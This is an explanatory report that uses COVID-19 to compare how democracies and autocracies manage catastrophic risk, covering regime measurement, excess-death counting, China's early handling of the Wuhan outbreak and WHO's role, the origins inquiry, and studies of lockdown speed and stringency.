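# COVID-19 as a test of how democracies and autocracies manage catastrophic risk

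## What was compared, and why regime type might matter

The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, China, in December 2019 and reached nearly every country within a few months. Governments of every kind had to respond to the same virus at roughly the same time, and researchers have used the results to ask whether democracies or autocracies manage a fast-moving catastrophe better. In *COVID-19 and democracy*, Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023) found 586 journal articles from the first two years that mentioned both subjects, though only 94 dealt with the two directly. Some writers have since asked the same question about sudden dangers from artificial intelligence.

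In the spring of 2020, autocracies seemed to be handling COVID-19 better than democracies. China had locked down Wuhan on 23 January and by late March was closing its temporary hospitals, while Spanish officials were using an ice rink as a morgue. The Chinese government argued, as The Conversation summarized it in 2021, that disagreement in democracies hinders collective action and disturbs "social harmony". The claim that autocracies suffered fewer COVID-19 deaths because of their form of government is called the "autocratic advantage". Kleinfeld (2020), in *Do Authoritarian or Democratic Countries Handle Pandemics Better?*, doubted it as early as 31 March because results varied within both regime types. Among autocracies, Singapore had done well and Iran very badly; among democracies, Italy and the United States had stumbled, but South Korea and Taiwan had not. She also noted that the disease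 had yet to hit poorer countries hard, so nobody could compare poor democracies with poor autocracies.

That first comparison covered a small part of the pandemic, and any judgment made in March 2021 left out most of the deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and a pandemic on 11 March. Most governments closed schools, borders and businesses that spring. Mass vaccination began in December 2020, too late to prevent the deadliest year, 2021, when the Delta variant spread. The milder but more contagious Omicron variant took over around the start of 2022. China kept its policy of stopping every outbreak until December 2022, and WHO ended the emergency in May 2023.

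### Sorting the countries

Regime type means whether a country is a democracy, an autocracy or a mixture, judged by its elections, civil liberties and limits on rulers. This report uses "autocracy" broadly, to mean any country whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Many autocracies in this sense are hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, for instance by holding real but unfair elections.

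The most common measurements of regime type come from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem asks detailed questions of more than 4,200 country experts, most of them academics or people from the media and civil society. About five experts answer on each topic for each country, according to *The “Regimes of the World” data* from Our World in Data. The experts also rate imaginary countries, which helps a statistical model adjust for some experts rating more strictly than others.

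V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has five parts: elected officials, clean elections, suffrage, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the parts and half is their product, so one very low score lowers the index sharply. With equal weights, a country that scored 0.9 on four parts and 0.1 on the fifth would have an average of 0.74, a product of about 0.07 and an index of about 0.40. The Liberal Democracy Index combines this electoral score with a score for civil liberties, the rule of law, and court and legislative checks on the executive.

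Some studies sort regimes into classes instead of using scores. V-Dem's reports do this with the rules from *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018). To count as a democracy, a country must score above 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, for both multiparty elections and free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index. Further tests divide democracies and autocracies into two classes each. The examples below come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

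| Class | What puts a country there | Example, with its 2025 liberal democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the chief executive, or none for the legislature | China, 0.04 |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but unfair ones or too little freedom around them | Russia, 0.06 |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with the freedoms that make them meaningful | Brazil, 0.70 |
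| Liberal democracy | All of that, plus effective checks on the executive and equality before the law | New Zealand, 0.79 |

Countries' regime classifications change, so a study of the pandemic needs to use the ones that applied at the time. The United States, for example, dropped to electoral democracy only in 2025.

Singapore shows how a threshold can separate countries with similar scores. Its liberal democracy score of 0.36 is slightly above those of Bolivia (0.35), Guyana (0.33) and Nigeria (0.31), yet V-Dem classes Singapore as an electoral autocracy and the other three as electoral democracies. V-Dem bases this distinction on elections and the freedoms around them. Singapore does well on law and checks on government (0.77, against Bolivia's 0.51) but scores only 0.43 on the electoral index.

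The dispute over India matters more. Its liberal democracy score had fallen from 0.57 in 2013 to 0.34 by V-Dem's 2021 report, according to FactChecker's *How India Is Now An 'Electoral Autocracy' In V-Dem's Report*. The Wire reported that V-Dem later dated India's move into electoral autocracy to 2017 and treated it as certain from 2019. Freedom House, an American organization that also rates countries, was less severe, moving India to "partly free", its middle category, in 2021. Indian critics reject the V-Dem label; Open's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026) calls it a mischaracterization fashionable among Western political scientists. Reclassifying India moves more than a sixth of the world's population from one group to the other when deaths are totaled by regime type, but only one of roughly 180 cases in a regression that counts each country once.

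In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cutoffs between classes arbitrary. Zambia, for example, was classed as an electoral autocracy from 1994 to 2004 with an electoral score of 0.49, then as an electoral democracy when its score barely passed 0.5. Lührmann and colleagues found that their classification differed from other datasets in 7 to 12 percent of country-years. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using the 0-to-1 scores directly, or by checking whether their results hold without the borderline countries.

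### Counting the dead

The choice of death measure can reverse a ranking of countries. In August 2021 The Conversation compared deaths per confirmed case, found 4.7 percent in China and 1.7 percent in the United States, and concluded that the figures for all countries did not support the claim of authoritarian superiority. But deaths per case depend heavily on how many mild cases a country's tests pick up. The United States had reported 188 deaths per 100,000 people, while China had reported fewer than one.

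Both of those figures use official COVID-19 deaths, meaning deaths that a government attributes to the disease under its own definition. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) defines a COVID-19 death as one from a compatible illness in a probable or confirmed case, unless there is a clear alternative cause such as an injury. Official counts miss people who died without a test, and they depend on officials naming the cause correctly. Excess mortality avoids the question of cause because it is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. Subtracting official COVID-19 deaths from the excess gives the mortality gap, and dividing the excess by official deaths gives the undercount ratio.

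Suppose that statisticians expect 10,000 deaths in a province over a year, that 11,500 people die, and that the government attributes 600 of those deaths to COVID-19. Then:

- excess mortality = 11,500 − 10,000 = 1,500
- mortality gap = 1,500 − 600 = 900
- undercount ratio = 1,500 ÷ 600 = 2.5

Some of the 900 people may have died of other illnesses because hospitals were full or because they avoided going to them, so officials did not necessarily hide 900 COVID-19 deaths. Restrictions also prevent deaths from other causes, such as influenza and road accidents, so a country can have COVID-19 deaths and still have negative excess mortality. The expected number of deaths is also an estimate. If the statisticians had put it at 10,300, the excess would be 1,200 and the ratio 2.0.

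WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, about 3.2 times the 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The ratio rose from nearly 2 in 2020 to about 10 by 2023, which WHO attributes largely to underreporting as countries tested less. Only about a third of the 61 million people who died in 2023 appear in the cause-of-death records that countries sent to WHO. Where a country's own data on deaths are missing or incomplete, WHO estimates the number with a model built on countries with good records. If poor records are more common among autocracies, the errors in these estimates will differ between autocracies and democracies.

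### Why the form of government might matter

The political scientist Stasavage argues in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* that democracy and autocracy each have a strength and a matching weakness. An autocracy with a capable state can act at once. When the Chinese Communist Party sealed off Wuhan, it did not have to show that the order was legal, and it faced no court challenge. The same control lets rulers ignore a danger or suppress news of it. Leaders in a democracy find it hard to suppress news or ignore popular demands, but power is dispersed, so action can be slow.

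He traces the pattern through famines going back a thousand years. In 1012 drought ruined the rice crop in the Yangtze valley. The emperor Zhenzong obtained 30,000 bushels of fast-ripening, drought-resistant rice seed and sent it to the stricken areas with officials who taught farmers to grow it. In 862, by contrast, the emperor Yizong had kept requisitioning food from two starving Chinese provinces to feed his armies in the south. England's Edward II could not have ignored the great famine that began in 1315, because he governed with a parliament. But he had only a few dozen officials under his direct command, and his attempts to control prices and grain exports had little effect.

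The English case is weaker evidence than it looks, because medieval England was not a democracy, as Stasavage says himself, and Edward most obviously lacked a bureaucracy. The contrast with Zhenzong may therefore reflect state capacity, the ability of a state's institutions to carry out its policies across its territory, more than who holds power. Stasavage credits only high-capacity autocracies with swift action, and expects autocracies with weak states to have the drawbacks of both regime types.

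The best-known argument in favor of democracies comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who held that famines do not happen in functioning democracies with a free press. He argued that newspapers and opposition parties bring news of hunger to governments that might prefer not to hear it, and that a government expects to lose the next election if it lets people starve. Autocrats face less of both pressures, and their subordinates have reason to hide failure. The two largest famines of the twentieth century, in the Soviet Union under forced collectivization and in China during the Great Leap Forward of 1958, fit the argument. Both governments caused the shortage, knew that people were starving, and did nothing. Applied to COVID-19, the argument implies that leaders who must face voters, journalists and open debate will hear of an outbreak sooner and try harder to save lives.

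Sen's argument about famine may apply less well to pandemics. He also observed that democratic India, which prevented famines, did much less about chronic undernourishment, which causes deaths that attract less attention. A pandemic in its first weeks is more like undernourishment in this respect, since infections multiply before anyone sees many deaths. Voters may not reward a leader who acts at that stage. American research that Stasavage cites found that voters reward incumbents for spending on disaster relief, but found no evidence that they reward spending on prevention. President Gerald Ford was ridiculed after he set out in 1976 to vaccinate the whole country against a new influenza that turned out to be far less deadly than experts had feared.

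Democracies need not be slow, either. Stasavage considers three ways they might act faster. They can give a leader emergency powers, which Germany's Weimar constitution did with disastrous results, and which Viktor Orbán used in 2020 to rule Hungary by decree. They can leave matters to local governments, but the Dutch Republic lost a naval battle to England in 1653 partly because its provinces and towns could refuse to pay for ships. The third way, which he prefers, is to build the capacity for prevention beforehand and keep emergency powers narrow, as Taiwan and South Korea did after earlier epidemics. Autocracies tend to be secretive, but there are exceptions. Kleinfeld reported that the openness of Singapore's prime minister had quickly stopped people from hoarding goods.

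### A natural experiment, loosely speaking

Countries became democracies or autocracies through their own histories, which also left them with different incomes, populations and health systems. Any such factor that is linked to both regime type and deaths is a confounder, meaning that it can create a false connection between the two. Writers often call the pandemic a natural experiment, but that term describes an event outside researchers' control that sorts people or places into groups almost at random, and the virus did not sort countries into democracies and autocracies.

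Age most clearly distorts comparisons of death rates between regime types, because COVID-19 mostly kills the old and democracies tend to have older populations. In a hypothetical example, the virus infects a tenth of every age group in two countries, killing 5 percent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 percent of other infected people. If a fifth of the first country's people are over 65 and a twentieth of the second's are, the first loses 108 people per 100,000 and the second about 35. The first country's death rate is about three times as high even though its government performed no worse. Wealth probably pushes the other way, since rich countries can afford better hospitals. Kleinfeld thought that experience with SARS (the deadly coronavirus of 2002–2003), public trust and state capability all mattered more to early success than regime type did.

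Exposure was unequal as well. Northern Italy had a large outbreak before most governments understood what was coming, while countries that the virus reached later had a warning, and those that held it off until 2021 could vaccinate people before it spread. Regime type may also affect how many deaths are counted, which is the outcome researchers are trying to explain. Statistical adjustment can account for age and income, but it is much less effective at correcting for luck in timing or for a government that conceals deaths.

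Even a perfect death rate would hide how a country arrived at it, and both Sen and Stasavage make claims about the earlier steps. Seven measures keep those steps apart:

- Early warning: how soon news of the danger reaches the government, the public and other countries.
- Speed: how quickly the government acts on the news.
- Compliance: how far people follow the rules, whether out of trust or out of fear.
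- Honest counting: how close official COVID-19 deaths come to excess mortality, allowing for deaths from other causes.
- Correction of mistakes: how soon a government abandons a policy that is failing.
- Invention of remedies: whether a country's scientists and companies produce tests, treatments and vaccines that work.
- Deaths: how many people the country lost, by excess mortality where possible.

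If Stasavage is right, capable autocracies should act fastest, and democracies should do best at early warning and honest counting. It is harder to predict which will correct mistakes faster. Open debate exposes errors sooner, but an unaccountable ruler can reverse a policy at once if someone dares to tell him it has failed.

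## Wuhan and the WHO: how the first warning reached the world

The International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 196 countries, set rules for how governments warn one another about epidemics. Governments revised them in 2005 after China had waited more than two months to report SARS. Under Article 6, a government that assesses an event as a possible international health emergency must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must then keep sending accurate and detailed data, such as laboratory results and case numbers. Article 9 lets WHO act on reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to respond. WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency, with advice from a committee of experts. WHO cannot punish a government that stays silent, and it needs a country's permission to investigate there.

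*How an outbreak became a pandemic*, a 2021 *Lancet* article by Singh, McNab and colleagues, compared the events of the first months with these duties. It used a chronology from the Independent Panel, an international inquiry led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. The article concluded that notification, recognition of spread between people and the emergency declaration could all have come sooner. It put even more weight on the slow response of many national governments, most of which did little in February 2020 even after the declaration.

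### The last week of December

Nobody knows exactly when the outbreak began. The Chinese government says the first known patient fell ill on 8 December 2019, while doctors from a Wuhan hospital put the date at 1 December. Doctors began to recognize the disease in the last week of December, according to *COVID-19 and China*, a 2020 chronology by the US Congressional Research Service. On 24 December, Wuhan Central Hospital sent fluid from a patient's lungs to Vision Medicals, a genomics company, which called back on 27 December to report a new coronavirus. That same day, Dr. Zhang Jixian, at another hospital, reported three members of one family with the same pneumonia. She reasoned that they were unlikely to have fallen ill together unless the disease was infectious.

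On the afternoon of 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals an "urgent notice" asking them to count such cases. Someone leaked it within 12 minutes. At about the same time, Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, read a laboratory report that wrongly identified a patient's virus as SARS, its close relative. She circled the finding in red and sent a picture to colleagues and a former classmate. Less than two hours later, Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist at the same hospital, passed the picture to his own classmates in a private chat group. Ai and Li were trying to warn other doctors, but the picture and the notice spread across social media overnight.

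The next morning, 31 December, the Chinese news outlet Yicai called the commission's public hotline, confirmed the notice and published a story. A reader posted a machine translation on ProMED, an American service that collects early reports of outbreaks, and WHO's headquarters saw it there. Thirty-nine minutes after that post, the commission issued its first public notice, which reported 27 cases, seven of them serious.

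WHO at first reported that China's government had alerted it on 31 December, but revised its chronology in April 2020, according to the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2020). Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, said that month that headquarters had learned of the outbreak from ProMED. The Independent Panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) adds that WHO's office in China noticed Wuhan's public bulletin. Such a bulletin is not a notification under Article 6, and Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law at Georgetown University, told BBC News (2021) that the failure to report "clearly was a violation". However, Article 6's 24-hour deadline runs from a government's assessment of the information, so it is debatable when the deadline passed. The breach of Article 10 is easier to show, because WHO formally asked for verification on 1 January and China replied on 3 January,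 about a day late, reporting 44 cases and no deaths.

Taiwan, which is not a member of WHO, also emailed the organization on 31 December. Its disease control agency cited news reports of at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan, said the local authorities did not believe the disease was SARS and had isolated the patients, and asked WHO for any relevant information. Taiwanese officials later argued that health professionals could tell from the mention of isolation that the disease might be spreading between people. A political dispute followed over whether WHO had ignored a warning. Medical Independent (2021) reported that the Independent Panel listed Taiwan's message among the early reports that WHO picked up. But the email was a request for information, did not mention spread between people, and drew on the same kind of news reports WHO had already seen.

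Taiwan acted on its own suspicions, announcing by 1 January that it would screen travelers. Two of its experts visited Wuhan on 13 January, where a Chinese health official told them that he could not exclude "limited" spread from person to person. One of the experts took this to mean that such spread was certainly happening.

### Three weeks of silence

On 1 January, Wuhan's police announced that they had "dealt with" eight people for spreading rumors about the pneumonia, and national state media repeated the announcement. A hospital official rebuked Ai Fen the next day and forbade her to discuss the cases even with her husband. On 3 January the police made Li Wenliang sign a letter stating that his message was false and had "severely disturbed social order". He caught the virus, entered the hospital on 12 January, and died on 7 February at 33. By then much of the Chinese public regarded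 him as a whistleblower.

China's National Health Commission gave scientists similar orders on 3 January, telling laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples and to publish nothing about the virus without permission. According to the Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020), which drew on internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings, three state laboratories had the complete genome by 5 January. A Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen finished its own sequence that day. The team told the commission that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the airways, and called for precautions in public places.

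The government did not confirm that the virus was new until 9 January, the day after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the discovery. It still did not release the genome. By then, the scientist Supaporn Wacharapluesadee in Thailand had partly sequenced a virus from a traveler from Wuhan, but she could not confirm that it was the same virus because China had published no sequence to compare it with. Zhang Yongzhen's team put its sequence online on 11 January without waiting for the government. The state laboratories released theirs within a day or so. On 12 January, health officials in Shanghai closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification", without giving a reason.

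The case numbers were misleading too. Wuhan's health commission reported 59 cases on 5 January, then published no updates while the city's legislature met from 6 to 10 January. On 11 January it lowered the total to 41, and it reported no new infections while the provincial legislature met from 12 to 17 January. The count began to rise again as soon as that session closed. Meanwhile, one patient who had surgery on 7 January infected 14 medical workers, and on 13 January Thailand confirmed the first case outside China.

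On 14 January, in a confidential teleconference, China's top health official told officials to prepare for a pandemic. The next day, Wuhan's health commission said publicly that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. On 18 January, the Wuhan neighborhood of Baibuting held its annual banquet for 40,000 households. The mayor later explained that it went ahead because officials had believed the virus spread only to a limited extent between people. On 20 January, Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, finally announced on the government's behalf that the virus was passing from person to person and had infected medical staff.

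The government then moved quickly. Xi Jinping, China's leader, ordered officials that evening to make the epidemic a priority. At 10 a.m. on 23 January, Wuhan stopped public transport and barred its 11 million residents from leaving. By then millions of people had left the city for the Lunar New Year holiday on 25 January. When WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

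Retrospective Chinese data cited by the Associated Press show that infections grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January, doubling about every four days. At that rate, the outbreak would have nearly tripled in the six days between the confidential teleconference and Zhong's announcement.

### Local officials, Beijing or WHO?

The evidence against local officials is the reprimands, the missing updates and a case count that did not change during political meetings. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reported that US intelligence agencies blamed Wuhan's authorities for most of the initial cover-up and thought those authorities had kept information from the central leadership. This fits the previous section's argument that an autocrat's subordinates have reason to hide failure. But Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on national television that Chinese law did not allow the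 city to release information about the outbreak without permission from higher authorities.

But Beijing could not plead ignorance after 31 December, when Wuhan told the National Health Commission about the cases and the commission sent experts. The commission itself issued the 3 January order that kept laboratories from publishing. Xi later said that he had called for measures against the virus at a leadership meeting on 7 January, although reports of the meeting at the time did not mention this. The evidence that Beijing caused delays is therefore strongest for the release of the genome and the admission that the virus spread between people, while Wuhan's officials bear more of the blame for what happened in December. The Independent Panel concluded in an interim report that both local and national authorities could have acted more forcefully in January, according to Health Policy Watch's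 *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*.

Career incentives played a part alongside political secrecy. Employees and outside scientists told the Associated Press that researchers at China's Center for Disease Control wanted to publish first because the agency promoted people for papers in prestigious journals. The false Wuhan count and the virus's unusual spike protein also led some of them to think that the virus did not spread easily between people.

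WHO acted quickly at first, asking for information as soon as it saw the ProMED post and alerting all governments on 5 January. It then repeated China's assurances for two weeks. On 14 January its expert Maria Van Kerkhove told reporters that limited spread between people was possible, and a few hours later WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it. The recordings show that officials were much less satisfied in private. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, complained that the government was sharing information only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. Officials praised China in public partly because they hoped to get more data that way, and several outside experts thought WHO might have lost its access altogether if it had confronted the government.

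WHO itself was responsible for some of the delay. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and was divided. According to a fact sheet on WHO's website (WHO 2020), the committee thought it too early to declare an emergency, partly because the rules offered no level of alarm between yes and no. The Independent Panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, eight days before the declaration (Health Policy Watch, *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*). The panel also thought WHO could have told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus was spreading between people until someone showed otherwise. Most governments did little after the declaration, so an earlier one would probably not have changed much. An earlier statement that people were infecting one another might have mattered more, because hospitals and airports would have known what to look for.

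### China's defense

China's government says it acted promptly and openly. Its 2020 white paper, *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*, begins with the hospital report of 27 December, then covers the public notice of 31 December and the sharing of the genome with WHO, according to a summary in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*. Officials say they informed WHO regularly from 3 January. They defend the order to laboratories as a safety measure and say they gave four government laboratories the same task to get consistent results.

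The scientific work was fast by past standards. In the SARS outbreak, a WHO-led group of scientists took months to identify the virus, and some Chinese scientists at first wrongly blamed chlamydia, a bacterium. This time, only 18 days passed between the hospital's first sample and the publication of the genome. Some scientists told the Associated Press that the wait was reasonable because a wrong answer can do more harm than a delay. Helen Clark partly agreed. Medical Brief quotes her as saying that detection and alert "may have been speedy" compared with earlier outbreaks, but that viruses move in minutes and hours.

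The comparison with SARS reflects better on China's scientists than on its government. Three laboratories had independently reached the same result by 5 January, so the need for accuracy can hardly explain the delay over the following week. About 600 people caught the virus in that week, by the Associated Press's count. Not every autocracy behaved this way. Congo was not a democracy either, yet Ryan told colleagues that such a lack of cooperation "would not happen in Congo", probably thinking of the 2018 Ebola outbreak.

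### The search for the origin

The dispute over information continued long after the emergency. In January and February 2021, a joint mission of Chinese and international experts met in China to study the virus's origin. Their report, published that March, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then set up a permanent group of independent experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), to re-examine the question.

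SAGO's 27 members reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favored a natural spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal (WHO, 2025). About 60 percent of the known cases from December 2019 were linked to Wuhan's Huanan Seafood Market or its surroundings, and nobody has found widespread cases from before that month. But the market may only have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere. The closest known relatives of the virus, from bats in China and Laos, are too distant to be its direct source. *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2* (Fletcher and Anderson, 2025) reports that SAGO ruled out imported frozen food, which China had promoted as an explanation, and found little support for deliberate manipulation of the virus. SAGO lacked the data to investigate or rule out a laboratory accident.

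WHO had asked China for hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. According to WHO, China supplied none of this. SAGO's chair, Marietjie Venter, was quoted as saying that China had provided hundreds of sequences, but her account matches WHO's on the animals and the laboratories. SAGO also asked Germany and the United States for unpublished intelligence and did not receive it.

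Data from the market show how much such information can matter. In early 2020, Chinese researchers found the virus in 73 of 923 samples from surfaces, drains and other parts of the market, but in none of 457 animal samples. They had not tested any raccoon dogs, a species that can catch the virus. Genetic data from the same samples appeared briefly on a public database in 2023, before China's Center for Disease Control restricted access. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* (2023) reports that foreign scientists who had downloaded the files found raccoon dog DNA in samples that contained the virus. This shows that susceptible animals were at the market shortly before the city cleared it, though not that they were infected. Researchers outside China learned this three years after the samples were taken. An investigation carried by The Philadelphia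 Inquirer (2024) found that Chinese authorities had closed laboratories, forced out foreign scientists and barred some Chinese researchers from leaving the country.

China's National Health Commission rejected parts of the SAGO report within three days. According to *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, the commission said that China had shared its data "without reservation" and that certain countries and individuals had manipulated the report. It also said that SAGO had reached no conclusion contrary to the joint study of 2021. Both reports found a natural origin more likely, but the joint study had all but dismissed a laboratory accident, while SAGO kept the possibility open because it lacked records that China would not supply.

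### What has changed since

Singh and colleagues wanted clearer duties to report outbreaks, and The Independent Panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021) quotes Singh calling for a WHO that could investigate rapidly. The panel proposed that WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and visit the sites at short notice, but governments have not given WHO a right of entry.

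The United States proposed a broad set of amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) in January 2022, and countries adopted a revised package in 2024. It took effect for most of them in September 2025. The package adds a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but no penalties for a government that conceals an outbreak. The United States rejected it in 2025 and left WHO in January 2026, and WHO lost what had been its largest single source of money.

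WHO's members also adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Under the annex, countries would rapidly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September 2026 they were still discussing what a country must do when it detects such a pathogen, Ramakrishnan reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). The United Nations adopted a separate declaration on pandemics that October, with 153 countries in favor and the United States, Israel and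 Argentina opposed, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

Of these proposals, visits at short notice look most likely to have brought the news out of Wuhan sooner. When WHO staff finally visited the city on 20 and 21 January, they learned of a cluster of infections among more than a dozen doctors and nurses. A team that had arrived two weeks earlier might have found the first signs of spread inside hospitals, if China had let it in. A rule on sharing sequences would have made the order of 3 January a clearer breach, but the IHR already required China to pass on laboratory results, and nothing happened when it delayed. The promise of vaccines in return may give poorer countries a reason to share, though it would probably have meant less to China, which can make its own. Freedom to publish would not have helped WHO much, because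 it did not have the genome or the patient data to publish.

Most of what the world learned before 20 January came from people who acted without the government's permission or beyond its reach: those who leaked the notices, the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters, Zhang Yongzhen's team and the Thai scientists. None of the reforms would protect a doctor like Li Wenliang from the police in his own city.

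## The lockdowns of 2020: speed, strictness and compliance

Most governments, democratic or not, did little in the weeks after WHO's declaration of 30 January 2020, though they no longer lacked information. Chinese doctors were already publishing studies of their patients. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) points out that such studies soon gave a good deal of information about which existing illnesses made the disease more dangerous. In one study from early February, doctors suspected that 41 percent of their patients in Wuhan had been infected in hospital. A few autocracies did worse than wait. Turkmenistan's government banned doctors from diagnosing COVID-19, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, quoted in Democracy Digest.

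In March, nearly all governments closed schools and canceled public events at almost the same time. They differed more over workplaces, travel and stay-at-home orders.

### Measuring rules and movement

Most comparisons of these measures rely on the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, in which researchers recorded the rules in more than 180 countries day by day. Its stringency index combines nine indicators: closures of schools, workplaces and public transport; limits on public events, gatherings, internal movement and international travel; stay-at-home orders; and public information campaigns.

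Each indicator has a scale of levels. For workplaces, 0 means no measure, 1 a recommendation to close, 2 compulsory closure of some sectors, and 3 compulsory closure of everything but essential work. The researchers subtract half a level if a rule covers only part of the country, divide by the indicator's highest level and multiply by 100. Compulsory closure of some sectors in a single region therefore scores (2 − 0.5) ÷ 3 × 100 = 50. The index is the average of the nine scores, so it runs from 0 to 100.

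The index is an average that gives an information campaign the same weight as a stay-at-home order. It records the rules governments wrote, whether or not the police enforced them or anyone obeyed them.

Researchers used mobile phone data to study compliance. Google published daily figures showing the percentage change in visits to shops, workplaces, stations and other places from a baseline in January and early February 2020. The figures were based on users who had turned on their location history. If visits to workplaces fell by 40 percent after a government closed offices, researchers could treat that as a rough sign of compliance.

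### Who acted first?

The first studies found that democracies were slower to impose restrictions. In *Rights and Deaths*, Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020) examined how far the virus had spread when governments closed schools, banned public meetings, shut workplaces and imposed compulsory lockdowns. By this measure, democracies reacted later than autocracies, and the most solidly democratic countries were especially slow. They concluded that governments find it hard to encroach on well-entrenched rights. Yet many democracies took the same steps as autocracies once the threat of death was severe enough. Democracies also differed widely from one another, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

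Imitation may account for some of the pattern. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examined members of the OECD, mostly rich democracies, in the spring of 2020. It found that governments based their decisions on what other countries were doing. The more democratic governments were slower to close schools and workplaces but more sensitive to other countries' choices. That would help explain why countries with very different outbreaks closed down at about the same time. However, few OECD members are autocracies, so the study mostly compares stronger democracies with weaker ones.

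Elections are another possible cause of delay. *Election Politics and Health Policy during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Murray, Parker and Wong, 2020) found that national restrictions were 34 percent looser where a president or prime minister faced an election within three months of the initial outbreak, and 23 percent looser where they faced one within six months. This fits the suggestion that voters may not reward a leader for early prevention. But election timing did not have the same effect on American governors, whose party mattered more.

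Later studies of more countries cast doubt on the idea that democracies were slow. Chiplunkar and Das (2020) compared 125 countries and found that non-democracies had stricter rules before their first case. Within a week of it, democracies had caught up on closures and limits on movement, and had overtaken non-democracies on testing, contact tracing and public information. Hallerberg and Wehner (2025), in *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, found that democracies locked down faster than autocracies across 188 countries. It mattered little whether a country's leader was a woman, a scientist or a populist (a politician who claims to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite). Countries with a doctor as health minister were less likely to lock down, perhaps because having a doctor in the post made it easier for a hesitant leader to justify waiting.

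Other researchers found no general difference. Sorsa and Kivikoski list a study of 152 countries in which neither democracy nor media freedom predicted how quickly restrictions tightened. Another study covered 186 countries from 30 January 2020 and used event history analysis, which estimates the chance on each day that a government will adopt a measure it has not yet taken. The researchers ran 3,696 versions of their model with different measures, definitions of democracy and control variables. Closed autocracies were faster to impose one level of workplace closure, but less democratic governments did not generally act sooner or more severely. Nor were they slower to lift restrictions, at least up to June 2021.

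These results conflict partly because the studies measure delay from different starting points. Suppose a government locks down in April, on the day of its country's first case. Its delay is zero if measured from that case, but more than two months if measured from WHO's declaration. The results also depend on whether a study includes countries that never locked down. Including an autocracy that refused to lock down makes autocracies look slower, but it has no effect on an average that covers only the countries that did.

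Hallerberg and Wehner designed their study to deal with such selection problems, so it deserves more weight than the papers from mid-2020. But the direction of the difference is too unstable to support a general claim that autocracies are faster. Averages that combine China with weakly administered autocracies are also a poor test of Stasavage's narrower claim about capable autocracies.

### Stricter rules, smaller response

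Overall, strictness differed little between freer and less free countries. Up to 10 December 2020, mean stringency was about 61 in countries with below-average Freedom House scores and 59 in freer countries. Differences in how people responded may have mattered more. *Disease and democracy* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2023), which combined daily data on lockdowns and movement in more than 130 countries, found that autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but that the same rules reduced movement less in autocracies than in democracies. *Covid-19 and the future of democracy* (Frey, Presidente and Chen, 2025) also reports this difference in movement. Countries with collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual, reduced movement more than individualist ones did.

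To illustrate the finding with invented numbers, suppose each point of stringency reduces movement by 0.5 percent in a democracy and 0.4 percent in an autocracy. The autocracy would then need stricter rules, with an index of 75, to achieve the same 30 percent fall in movement that the democracy achieves with an index of 60.

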